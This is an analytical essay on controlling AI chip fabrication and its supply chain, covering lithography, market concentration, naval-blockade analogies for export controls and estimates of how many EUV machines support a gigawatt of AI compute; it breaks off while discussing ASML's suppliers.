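# Controlling chip fabrication and its supply chain before frontier AI training capacity is built

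## How an AI chip is made and who controls each stage

Frontier training capacity is the stock of chips, memory, networking, buildings and power that a developer needs to train the most capable AI models. Its central component is the accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic used in AI. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. Only a few firms can make such chips, and even fewer can make the machines that chipmakers use. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre can be built in under a year. Governments and companies that want training capacity, or want to keep it from a rival, therefore compete over factories, tools and materials before the data centres exist. Much of that competition concerns chokepoints, which are concentrated points of supply whose closure disrupts a much wider system.

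### Design, masks and wafers

An accelerator begins as a design. Engineers lay out billions of transistors, the chip's tiny electronic switches, with electronic design automation software, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry (core intellectual property, or core IP) to avoid drawing everything afresh. American vendors, of which Synopsys and Cadence are the largest, held 96% of the software market around 2021, according to Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. American firms held another 52% of core IP, and Arm, a British firm with a Japanese owner, held 43%. The United States also leads in design itself, with 46% of world revenue in 2021 by the count that Kwang and Lee give in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

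This lead may be harder to defend than it looks. Lin points out that software and circuit blocks move between countries more easily than machines do, and that China, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries all design logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data). Nvidia also has an advantage in the software that runs on its chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) notes that this is one reason Chinese developers still prefer its hardware for training.

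Photomasks and wafers must be ready before production starts. A mask maker turns the design into photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern for each layer. A wafer maker purifies quartz into silicon, melts it, forms it into a cylindrical ingot and slices the ingot into thin discs called wafers.

### Printing and carving the circuit

The wafer then goes to a fab, a factory that builds chips layer by layer. The fab repeats roughly the same cycle for each layer. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a very thin film, and a coater spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the film. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes away part of the resist, leaving some of the film bare. An etching tool carves the bare parts, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining resist. Polishing tools flatten the wafer dozens of times during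 production, and inspection tools check for defects and misaligned layers while the fab can still correct the process.

Lithography sets the limit on how fine the circuit can be. The usual formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the narrowest line that one exposure can print:

narrowest line = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, and for a dense repeating pattern it cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Finer lines therefore require a shorter wavelength or a larger NA.

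The more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Immersion DUV puts a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35 and reduces the narrowest line to about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, and the standard model, with an aperture of 0.33, can print lines of about 10 nm by the same calculation. The shorter wavelength required changes to almost everything else in the machine. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) describes a laser that strikes tin droplets 50,000 times a second to produce the light, and mirrors in a vacuum where a DUV machine has lenses in air. TrendForce puts the price of an EUV machine at $100–300 million, compared with $20–50 million for a DUV machine. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, according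 to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

A fab without EUV can still print lines finer than 36 nm by multipatterning, which means exposing one layer several times and placing each exposure's lines in the gaps left by the previous one. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* takes the 7 nm process node as the practical limit of this method with immersion DUV. A process node is a named generation of chipmaking technology. A smaller number means denser circuits, but a 7 nm chip doesn't have to contain any feature that measures 7 nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began producing at 7 nm with immersion DUV and multipatterning in 2018, used EUV for 5 nm in 2020 and now makes chips at 2 nm.

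Multipatterning takes more machine time and lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because every added exposure can introduce a defect or a misalignment. These losses compound. If each exposure spoiled 1% of the chips, a figure chosen for illustration, 74% would still work after 30 exposures and 55% after 60. The fab pays for the whole wafer either way, so each working chip would cost about a third more with 60 exposures than with 30, not counting the extra machine time.

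Most accelerator designers own no fab and hire a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), while Samsung of South Korea took 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share at 73%. Both counts include older chips for cars and appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's share of accelerator production. Samsung is the only other firm in TrendForce's top ten with processes at 3 nm and below, and TSMC took over 92% of the two firms' combined foundry revenue. That figure is only a rough guide to TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking, because it includes revenue from older processes and leaves out Intel's own fabs.

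TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) says Intel and Samsung both had devices made at 2 nm, the newest node, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, and it expected TSMC's first in the third quarter. But Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung was still working to raise its 2 nm yield that summer, and a customer who needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators cares more about yield and volume than about who launched first.

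### Memory, packaging and the server

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked so that they can sit right beside the processor and exchange data with it over many connections at once. Three firms make almost all of it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and the American firm Micron had 18%. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so the order within the group can change quickly, even though no other firm has joined it.

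HBM is made in the same factories as other memory. S&P Global (2026) reports that memory makers are shifting capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM, and that prices for the remaining conventional DRAM are rising. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026), the same three firms had 88% of the whole DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026, and China's CXMT had 9%.

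Advanced packaging joins the processor and the HBM stacks into one unit on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, CoWoS, is the best known. Packaging was once the low-cost part of chipmaking, and much conventional packaging still takes place in China, Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines, but advanced packaging uses deposition, etching and lithography tools much like those in a fab. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC's supply of advanced packaging was tight in mid-2026. Once the finished accelerators have been tested, a server maker mounts them on boards with ordinary processors, networking chips, power supplies and cooling, and the server goes to a data centre.

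### The leading firms and their shares

The market for tools that coat wafers with photoresist is nearly as concentrated as lithography. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 91% of the market for coaters and developers in 2025, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026). Envalith wrote the report at Tokyo Electron's request, but the figure is plausible given Lin's older figure of 96% for Tokyo Electron and Screen, another Japanese company, combined. For most other tools, the best public market shares come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which uses revenue that toolmakers report to TechInsights.

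| Stage | Leading firms | Market share | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | US 96% | about 2021, Lin |
| Core IP | Arm (UK), US firms | US 52%, UK 43% | about 2021, Lin |
| Advanced photomasks | Japanese and US firms | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% | about 2021, Lin |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024, CSET |
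| Photoresist coaters and developers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 91% | 2025, Envalith |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | 98.7%, 1.3% | 2024, AI Futures Project |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 2025, TechInsights |
| Dry etching tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024, CSET |
| Polishing tools | Applied Materials (US) | US 60% | 2024, CSET |
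| Inspection tools | KLA (US) | among the five largest toolmakers of any kind | 2025, TechInsights |
| Foundry production, all nodes | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | US and Japanese firms | US 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | 2024, CSET |

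ETO, the observatory that publishes the data behind Lin's and CSET's country shares, assigns each firm to the country of its ultimate parent, regardless of where its factories are. Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but CSET counts it as Chinese because a Beijing state investor bought it in 2016. The shares also depend on how each category is defined. TrendForce gives ASML about 94% of the lithography market in 2024, while CSET gives the whole of the Netherlands 79%. TrendForce divides the market among ASML, Nikon and Canon only. CSET's category is probably wider, since the same data set also lists electron-beam and laser machines that draw patterns without a mask. For AI chips, the narrower figures for immersion DUV and EUV are more relevant.

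### Why so few firms

High fixed costs explain part of the concentration. Tokyo Electron spent ¥277.8 billion on research in its last financial year, about 11% of its revenue, and a newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale before its first sale. EUV was a more extreme case. ASML spent well over a decade developing it before it was commercial, and the AI Futures Project doubts that ASML could have continued without investment from TSMC, Intel and Samsung, its future customers. Nikon and Canon, its rivals in earlier machines, never released a commercial EUV product.

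Money alone cannot buy what the incumbents learned in their customers' fabs. A lithography machine must align each layer with the one beneath it quickly, and its maker learns what goes wrong by watching it process millions of production wafers. ASML uses those data to design its next model. A TSMC director responsible for EUV described the two companies as "one team". Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) reports that Tokyo Electron's chief executive also credits close work with chipmakers for part of his firm's lead. He has an interest in saying so, but CSET's figures are consistent with his claim. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese toolmakers gained eight percentage points in polishing, one of the simpler steps, and almost nothing in lithography.

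An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. ASML makes only about 15% of them and buys the rest from suppliers, the most important of which it has closed off to rivals. It bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013, and in 2016 it paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics and supplies no one else. Its contracts also forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to other firms.

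Customers then reinforce ASML's lead. A drop in yield can cost a fab far more than it saves by buying a second-best machine, and because different brands align layers slightly differently, even a good rival machine can spoil chips when used alongside ASML's. TrendForce calls mixed purchasing nearly impossible, which seems too strong for older equipment but fits immersion machines better. Nikon still had 43% of the market for dry (non-immersion) 193 nm machines around 2021, while its share of the immersion market fell from about 9% to 1.3% in roughly three years.

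### Three meanings of control

Controlling a stage of this chain can mean owning it, having first claim on its output, or having the legal power to stop its sales. Different parties often hold these powers over the same factory.

A firm that owns a stage of production has the know-how and decides whether to expand capacity. ASML owns EUV machine production, and TSMC owns most of the world's advanced foundry capacity. Customers don't gain that know-how by buying the product, however much they pay.

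Customers can secure priority over a factory's output by contract. SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers for at least half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, and Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, has already allocated all of its 2027 output, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, which relays a Korea Herald report. Later buyers may find nothing left, even though these customers own none of the factories and no law forbids the sale.

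States have legal power over the supply chain even when they neither make nor buy the equipment. ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to ship an EUV machine to China, and none has gone there since the United States pressed the Dutch government to block one such sale in 2019. A government can refuse an export licence to keep a machine from a rival, but doing so does not increase chip production at home.

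## Why act early: the maritime idea of controlling the approaches

When a government refuses an export licence for a lithography machine, any effect comes several years later, when its rival makes fewer accelerators than it otherwise would have. The data centres the rival is building that year are unaffected. One argument for refusing anyway draws on the naval idea that a power wanting to control a strait should first control its approaches, the waters leading to it. For chips, the strait is the supply of finished accelerators and the data centres that use them. The approaches are the earlier stages of the supply chain, which include tools, components, materials and reserved factory capacity.

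### Control of passage at sea

In *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911), the British naval historian Julian Corbett started from the fact that nobody can own the open sea. An army can live off conquered land and keep others out of it, but a navy can do neither at sea, where either side can have only the right of passage. Corbett therefore defined command of the sea as control of maritime communications, the routes along which a country's trade and forces move.

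Corbett did not expect such control to be complete. Even after Britain destroyed French naval power at Quiberon Bay in 1759, it lost a transport ship to capture between Cork and Portsmouth. He thought a side had control once its enemy could trade or move troops only at prohibitive risk. The same standard is sensible for export controls, since a few smuggled machines don't show that a control has failed.

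Corbett also asked where along a route a navy should act. Trade is concentrated at its terminals, the ports where voyages begin and end, and less so at focal points such as Gibraltar and Singapore, where geography makes routes converge. The stretches between are mostly empty. The Hoover Institution describes a similar pattern today, in which more than 80% of world trade by volume moves by sea and the sea lanes run through a few narrow passages.

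Corbett thought the strongest attack on trade was to occupy the enemy's terminals, so his work doesn't support a rule that farther out is always better. New weapons forced blockaders to keep their distance. In the age of sail, a blockading squadron could sit just beyond the range of the shore guns, but by 1911 it had to stay outside the range of destroyers at night and submarines by day. Close blockade had also always been exhausting. It tended to tie up a larger force than the one it was watching, and one British authority in 1794 wanted at least a quarter of the blockading ships in port at any time.

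Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American officer whose books shaped naval policy before the First World War, wrote about controlling the approaches as a matter of defence and the protection of trade. In an 1890 passage reproduced in *Alfred T. Mahan on Sea Power*, he asked for a navy that could at least "keep clear the chief approaches" to its own country and hold an enemy far from the coast, as well as out of the ports. He valued posts such as Gibraltar, Malta and Louisbourg, at the mouth of the Gulf of St Lawrence, chiefly for their strategic position. As HistoryNet explains, Mahan's priority was destroying the enemy's main fleet, while Corbett put control of communications ahead of that.

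*Naval Strategy and Operations in Narrow Seas* (Vego, 2000) treats enclosed waters as a different problem from the open ocean. It covers both sea control, the ability to use an area, and sea denial, the ability to stop an enemy from using it. Refusing an export licence is a form of denial.

In *There Are No Strategic Chokepoints*, McGrath, a retired US Navy captain, recalls the British admiral John Fisher's boast that Britain held the "five keys to the world": Dover, Gibraltar, Suez, Malacca and the Cape of Good Hope. McGrath thinks these passages matter less now. In the version of his article published by The National Interest, he points out that long-range weapons can threaten several straits from one place, and that ships can bypass Malacca. He wants planners to ask which seas matter and to treat straits as only one means of controlling them. His argument supports looking at the approaches,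 but the Malacca example also shows that traffic can take another route.

### The distant blockade of Germany, 1914–18

Ships from Germany's North Sea ports can leave that sea mainly through the Strait of Dover, about 33 km across at its narrowest, or the much wider gap between Scotland and Norway. When war began in 1914, Britain held these exits and kept its main fleet away from the German ports, where mines, submarines and torpedo boats would have worn it down. Minefields and patrols guarded the strait. In the north, a line of cruisers, many of them converted passenger liners, stopped merchant ships, while the battle fleet waited in Orkney in case the German fleet came out.

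German merchant ships soon vanished from the oceans. Neutral trade was much harder to control, because a cargo unloaded in Rotterdam or Copenhagen could go on to Germany by rail. Britain had to find out who the real buyers were, so it intercepted cables and inspected cargo papers. It also blacklisted firms, and later tried to limit the neutral countries' imports to roughly what they had used themselves before the war.

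Severe hunger reached German cities in the winter of 1916–17, more than two years after the blockade began. Historians still disagree about how much of the hunger was due to the blockade and how much to bad harvests, the loss of farm workers and poor administration. Germany's stocks, its own farms and its trade with neutral neighbours delayed the blockade's effect.

Germany also had a substitute for one vital material. The blockade cut off Chilean nitrate, which Germany had used for fertiliser and explosives. But the chemical company BASF had opened a plant in 1913 that made ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and by 1915 it was turning ammonia into nitrates for munitions. Farms still went short because the army had priority, but Germany could keep making munitions.

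Corbett wrote before the war that once a fleet has seized the enemy's communications, it can do little more than hold them and wait, and the advantage of surprise passes to the other side. He observed that Britain's weaker enemies usually preferred to put up with a commercial blockade in the hope that chance or "the development of fresh force" would rescue them. Germany's fresh force was the submarine, which it used against Britain's trade. The unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917 did great damage and helped bring the United States into the war against Germany.

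The blockade is good evidence that control from a distance can work, though slowly. It is weaker evidence for acting early, because Britain started only when the war did and everyone could see the need. The case for acting early rests on the slowness, because if a control takes years to work, an emergency may end before a control imposed in response has any effect.

### Watching and cutting a network

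A theory of networks fits chips better than a map does, because chips don't travel along one sea lane. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) developed such a theory to explain cases like the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018. Many of those penalties fell on foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. The penalties hurt these firms because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions.

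Large networks tend to develop hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub against others if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The state can watch what passes through the hub and learn what its adversaries are doing, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut adversaries off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

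A state may be able to watch a network without being able to cut others off from it. The United States could do both with SWIFT, the financial messaging system banks depend on, provided its allies agreed. On the internet, it could make American firms hand over information but lacked the institutions to force other states off the network. Chipmaking tools look more like SWIFT. The United States needed the Dutch government to stop ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China. It can also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, but allied consent still makes enforcement much easier.

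Cutting off a fab's equipment and servicing also conflicts with monitoring the fab. A toolmaker that sells to a fab and services its machines knows roughly what the fab can make. A government that ends the sales and service visits loses much of that knowledge and has less warning when a domestic replacement begins to work.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of bargaining advantage. If a state wants concessions, it has to be willing to restore supply when it gets them. A state that only wants its rival to have fewer accelerators can keep the supply closed, but it has little to offer in a negotiation. Governments sometimes say that one control serves both purposes, even though the two call for different behaviour.

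The main theoretical objection comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. As Farrell and Newman describe their view, global networks have several possible hubs, and lopsided dependence tends to shrink as others fill the gaps. Farrell and Newman disagree and think the imbalances endure. For export controls, both views could be right on different timescales, since a hub that lasts ten years would outlast a firm's plans for its next data centre but not a state's plans for an industry.

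Concentration alone doesn't make a stage worth controlling. In *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, a Wilson Center paper, Wood (2026) uses "chokepoint" only for a point that a larger system has to pass through or depend on, and where a disruption does harm far outside the place or industry in which it happens. By this definition, a general shortage of skilled workers constrains chipmaking but usually isn't a chokepoint, because the workers aren't concentrated at one point whose failure would block everything else. Wood does count Taiwan's advanced chip production as a chokepoint. EUV lithography also meets the definition easily. A polishing tool with several capable makers probably doesn't, even though polishing is essential.

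### The argument for going upstream

Put as premises, the case for early control of chipmaking runs as follows:

1. The upstream stages have fewer suppliers than the downstream ones.
2. A rival needs longer to copy what those suppliers make.
3. A government can more easily see who is buying it.
4. A refusal upstream takes longer to reduce the number of accelerators.
5. So a government that wants its rival to have fewer accelerators on some future date has to act well before that date, and probably before it can show that they will matter.

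Upstream stages have fewer suppliers for some tools but not for others. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, while TSMC has some competitors in advanced chipmaking. But TSMC's share of the foundry market is larger than any one country's share of the market for deposition tools. Moving controls upstream helps only where the earlier stage has fewer alternative suppliers.

How quickly a technology or supplier can be replaced varies just as much. ASML took well over a decade to develop EUV, but replacing a source of materials can be far quicker. *The Maritime Logic for Semiconductor Resilience* (2026), from the National Maritime Foundation, an Indian research institute, says that qualifying a new supplier often takes several months. A delay of that length can stop a fab that keeps small stocks, but it is far too short to hold back a national industry. The paper does support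 the general point that a chip industry's weakness begins upstream, in the gases and minerals its factories need every day.

The easiest premise to accept is that chipmaking machines are more visible than the chips they make. An EUV machine is enormous, and ASML ships only a few dozen a year, which its own engineers have to install. AI accelerators leave factories in huge numbers and fit in a suitcase, and a buyer can resell them or rent them out over the internet to a customer in another country. But knowing where a machine is isn't enough to know what it is used for, because the same immersion DUV machine can print chips for cars or for AI. Upstream controls therefore also restrict a lot of ordinary industry that nobody meant to restrain.

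The delay occurs because a fab that loses access to new tools still has its installed base, the machines already delivered and running. It can keep making chips for years if it can get spare parts and repairs. At first, it loses only the ability to expand.

### How long a control lasts

A small model makes the timing clearer. Start a clock on the day a government imposes a control. Let L be the time until the rival's stocks run out, and S the time until a substitute arrives in useful quantity. The control binds only between those two dates:

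useful life = S − L, if S is later than L; otherwise zero

For materials and finished accelerators, "stocks" has its ordinary meaning. For tools, it also includes the spare capacity of machines already installed, so L is the point at which the rival wants more chips than its existing machines can make.

The figures below are invented to show the reasoning and are not estimates for any real tool or country. Suppose a control on chipmaking tools has an L of 3 years and an S of 10 years, and a control on finished accelerators has an L of 6 months and an S of 3 years.

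| | Control on tools (upstream) | Control on accelerators (downstream) |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks run out (L) | 3 years | 0.5 years |
| Substitute arrives (S) | 10 years | 3 years |
| Useful life (S − L) | 7 years | 2.5 years |
| Control starts today; accelerators matter most in years 1–3 | binds for 0 of 2 years | binds for 2 of 2 years |
| Control starts today; accelerators matter most in years 5–8 | binds for 3 of 3 years | binds for 0 of 3 years |
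| Control starts in year 4.5; accelerators matter most in years 5–8 | binds for 0.5 of 3 years | binds for 2.5 of 3 years |

The tool control lasts nearly three times as long, but it does not help against a danger that arrives next year, so a government needs the downstream control for that. If the danger is five years away, a tool control that starts now covers the whole period.

The numbers in the last row seem to favor waiting over acting early. A government that waited until year 4.5 and then stopped accelerator sales would still cover most of the critical period, and it would have had four and a half more years to find out whether a ban was needed.

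The downstream control looks worse if the rival expects it. If the rival builds up an extra year of stocks and starts work on a substitute two years before the control begins, L for accelerators rises to 1.5 years and S falls to 1, so the control never binds. The same preparation against the tool control raises L to 4 years and lowers S to 8, which leaves four useful years. The downstream control works well as a surprise, but it won't surprise the rival much if the government has debated it in public for years.

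The two controls can also support each other. In the example, the accelerator ban binds from month six to year 3, and the tool control binds from year 3 to year 10. But the rival needs tools to make domestic substitutes for imported accelerators. Its first home-made accelerators in year 3 would come from machines it already had, and without more machines their number could not grow much until year 10. A tool control can therefore keep an accelerator ban useful for longer than the ban's own S suggests.

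Reserving capacity also fits the maritime model, though the party in control is usually a customer. If one buyer contracts for most of a memory maker's output, competing buyers run short of memory once their stocks are gone. The shortage lasts until some memory maker adds capacity, which can mean building a new fab.

Real controls take effect and wear off more gradually than this. Stocks dwindle over time, and the first substitutes are often expensive and unreliable. A rival may have a working machine at S and still need years to build enough of them, so any forecast of S should specify how many machines are needed and how well they must work.

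### What acting early costs

A government that imposes controls early takes losses before it knows whether the controls were needed. Its toolmakers lose sales and therefore have less money for research. Its allies may resent giving up business for a danger they can't yet see. If C is the cost, B the benefit should the accelerators turn out to matter, and p the probability that they will, then acting early is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C. For example, with invented values of 10 for C and 40 for B, the government should act if it thinks p is above 25%. Waiting would improve its estimate of p, but each year of waiting would also delay an already slow control by a year and might reduce B.

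The other drawback of acting early is that it warns the rival. A rival that can buy good foreign tools has little reason to pay for worse domestic ones, but a ban immediately gives every fab in the country a reason to do so. In the example above, the domestic substitute arrived in year 10. Suppose it would have taken until year 15 if sales had continued. The controller then gains seven years of restriction, from year 3 to year 10, but gives up five years in which the rival would still have depended on its tools. This is worthwhile if the important years for AI fall before year 10, but may well be a mistake if they fall later.

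Farrell and Newman raise the same concern about networks in general, noting that these tools could be overused and discussing how targeted states respond. Each use gives other countries, including those never targeted, a reason to build routes around the hub.

A firm that reserves capacity early takes a smaller risk than a government that bans tool sales early. If the firm prepays for memory it turns out not to need, it can often resell the memory or use it for something else, and its orders encourage the supplier to expand. A government that imposes a ban too early has no asset to resell and may have helped create a competitor.

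## From lithography machines to gigawatts: lead times and arithmetic

How early a firm or government has to act depends on how long each stage of the supply chain takes to expand, and the stages differ by years. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres. In a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he estimated that a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, with Amazon's fastest taking eight months. The fab also has to wait for its EUV machines.

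### Counting back from 2030

TSMC's current projects roughly fit Patel's range. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) reports that TSMC has decided to build another 3 nm fab in Tainan. TSMC expects mass production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the plan in October 2026. TSMC already runs fabs in Tainan and may have prepared the site earlier, so a fab elsewhere could well take longer. Installing the tools also takes time after the building is finished. According to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), TSMC has completed construction of its second Arizona factory and is still installing the tools, with volume production due to start in the third quarter of 2027.

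ASML assembles each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and retests it, a process that Patel says takes many months. Customers also order long before delivery. By ASML's July results call, they had ordered nearly all the standard EUV machines it planned for 2027 and a significant number for 2028, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

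A leading-edge wafer spends three to five months in the fab because it goes through thousands of steps. Packaging and testing add another month or two. These are rough industry figures and vary by product.

Suppose a developer wants a new cluster to start running in January 2030, on chips from a new fab. The table below works backwards from that date. The fab and data-centre times are Patel's, and the two-year wait for EUV machines is based on how far ahead ASML's customers were ordering in mid-2026. The other times are assumptions.

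| Task | Finish by | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and test the accelerators | January 2030 | 3 months | October 2029 |
| Package and test chips, build servers | October 2029 | 2 months | August 2029 |
| Process the wafers | August 2029 | 4 months | April 2029 |
| Build the data centre | October 2029 | 8–12 months | October 2028 to February 2029 |
| Install EUV machines and prepare the production line | April 2029 | 9 months | July 2028 |
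| Wait for delivery of the EUV machines | July 2028 | 2 years | July 2026 |
| Build the fab | April 2029 | 2–3 years | April 2026 to April 2027 |

On this schedule, work on the fab has to begin 18 to 34 months before work on the data centre. The chipmaker has to order its EUV machines by July 2026, more than two years before data centre construction has to start. The table assumes that Patel's two to three years include the time to reach volume production. If they cover only construction, even the quickest fab has to be started by July 2026.

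A single developer can avoid most of this wait if it gets capacity in an existing fab ahead of other customers. Production of its wafers then only has to start by April 2029. But developers can't all do this at once, so the total supply of chips in 2030 still depends on decisions chipmakers are making now about fabs and machines.

### From exposures to gigawatts

Patel estimates how much data-centre capacity EUV machines can support. He measures capacity by the power the servers draw, so a data centre with a gigawatt of AI chips needs perhaps 20–30% more electricity once cooling and losses are included. For example, he estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.

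A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV:

55,000 wafers × 20 exposures = 1.1 million EUV exposures

The 5 nm and DRAM wafers add about 900,000 exposures, bringing Patel's total to about 2 million. He doesn't split the 900,000 between the two, but almost all of them must come from DRAM. Even if each 5 nm wafer also took 20 exposures, the 5 nm wafers would account for only 120,000. That would leave 780,000, or between four and five for each DRAM wafer.

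Patel then assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 wafers × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 591,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines

He rounds this up to three and a half machines, which can supply the exposures for a new gigawatt of chips every year they run.

By his count, chipmakers already had 250–300 EUV machines in March 2026. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could support 200 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

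AI is far from using every machine today. Patel estimates that America is adding about 20 GW in 2026 and has over 70% of the world's AI data centres, which suggests that a little under 30 GW is being added worldwide. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that would require about 100 machines, or 33–40% of the 250–300. This estimate is rough because many of the chips going into data centres this year are older than Rubin. The other machines make phone and PC chips, ordinary server processors and other memory.

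Patel estimates that 3.5 EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, a small fraction of the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt data centre, chips included. His price per machine may be a little high for now. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts ASML's revenue from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 at $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each. At that price, 3.5 machines would cost roughly $950 million.

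Either way, the comparison is between equipment that lasts for years and a single year's output. Over ten years, the same 3.5 machines could support 10 GW of chips, for data centres costing $500 billion at Patel's price. But EUV accounts for only about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer, so $1.2 billion is far less than the full price of the factory equipment behind a gigawatt.

This ratio gives a government that wants to limit a rival's computing power a reason to restrict the machines. At Patel's rate, withholding 35 machines would prevent the rival from making about 10 GW of new chips a year, provided it had everything else it needed.

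### How far the answer moves

The whole estimate fits in one formula:

gigawatts a year = machines × AI's share of machine time × exposures per machine per year ÷ exposures per gigawatt

The next table changes Patel's assumptions and keeps the number of machines at 700. Without his rounding, his own figures give 207 GW.

| Change to Patel's assumptions | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
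|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 207 |
| 50 wafers an hour | 5.1 | 138 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 1.1 | 635 |
| 15 EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer | 2.9 | 240 |
| 25 EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer | 3.8 | 182 |
| Three more exposures per DRAM wafer | 4.2 | 165 |
| AI gets half of machine time | 3.4 | 103 |
| AI gets a quarter of machine time | 3.4 | 52 |
| 150 wafers an hour, and AI gets half of machine time | 1.7 | 207 |

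Adding or removing five exposures per 3 nm wafer changes the answer by less than a fifth. Memory could matter slightly more, because ASML says the newest DRAM generations use more EUV layers than earlier ones. The largest uncertainties by far are the speed of the machines and the share of their time used for AI.

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is well below the speeds ASML advertises. Tom's Hardware reports 230 wafers an hour for the current model and 260 for one due in early 2027. Machines run below their rated speed in production because some layers need a larger dose of light, and the older machines in the fleet have lower rated speeds. These reasons probably don't explain a threefold gap in 2030, when machines shipped from 2027 onwards will likely make up more than half of the fleet. Patel said he was ignoring improvements in speed to keep the sums simple, so his 3.5 machines per gigawatt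 is better read as a cautious figure for the present fleet than as a forecast for 2030.

His assumption that AI gets all the machine time, by contrast, makes his estimate too high. If the fleet ran twice as fast as he assumes and AI got half of its time, the estimate would still be 207 GW. Estimates from about 100 to 400 GW a year seem defensible.

### Why ASML can't simply double its output

Patel divides an EUV machine into four main parts, each with its own suppliers. Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source. The source fires a laser at each falling droplet of tin three times, first to expand it, then to shape it and finally to make it emit EUV light. ASML wants to raise the source's power from 500 to 1,000 watts, so Cymer has to improve the design while increasing production.

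Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel thinks each machine has about 18, so 60 machines need roughly 1,100 mirrors and 110 machines would need about 2,000. Each mirror has many extremely thin, even coatings, and a small defect in a coating or in the mirror's curve can ruin it. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and a new employee can't learn it quickly.

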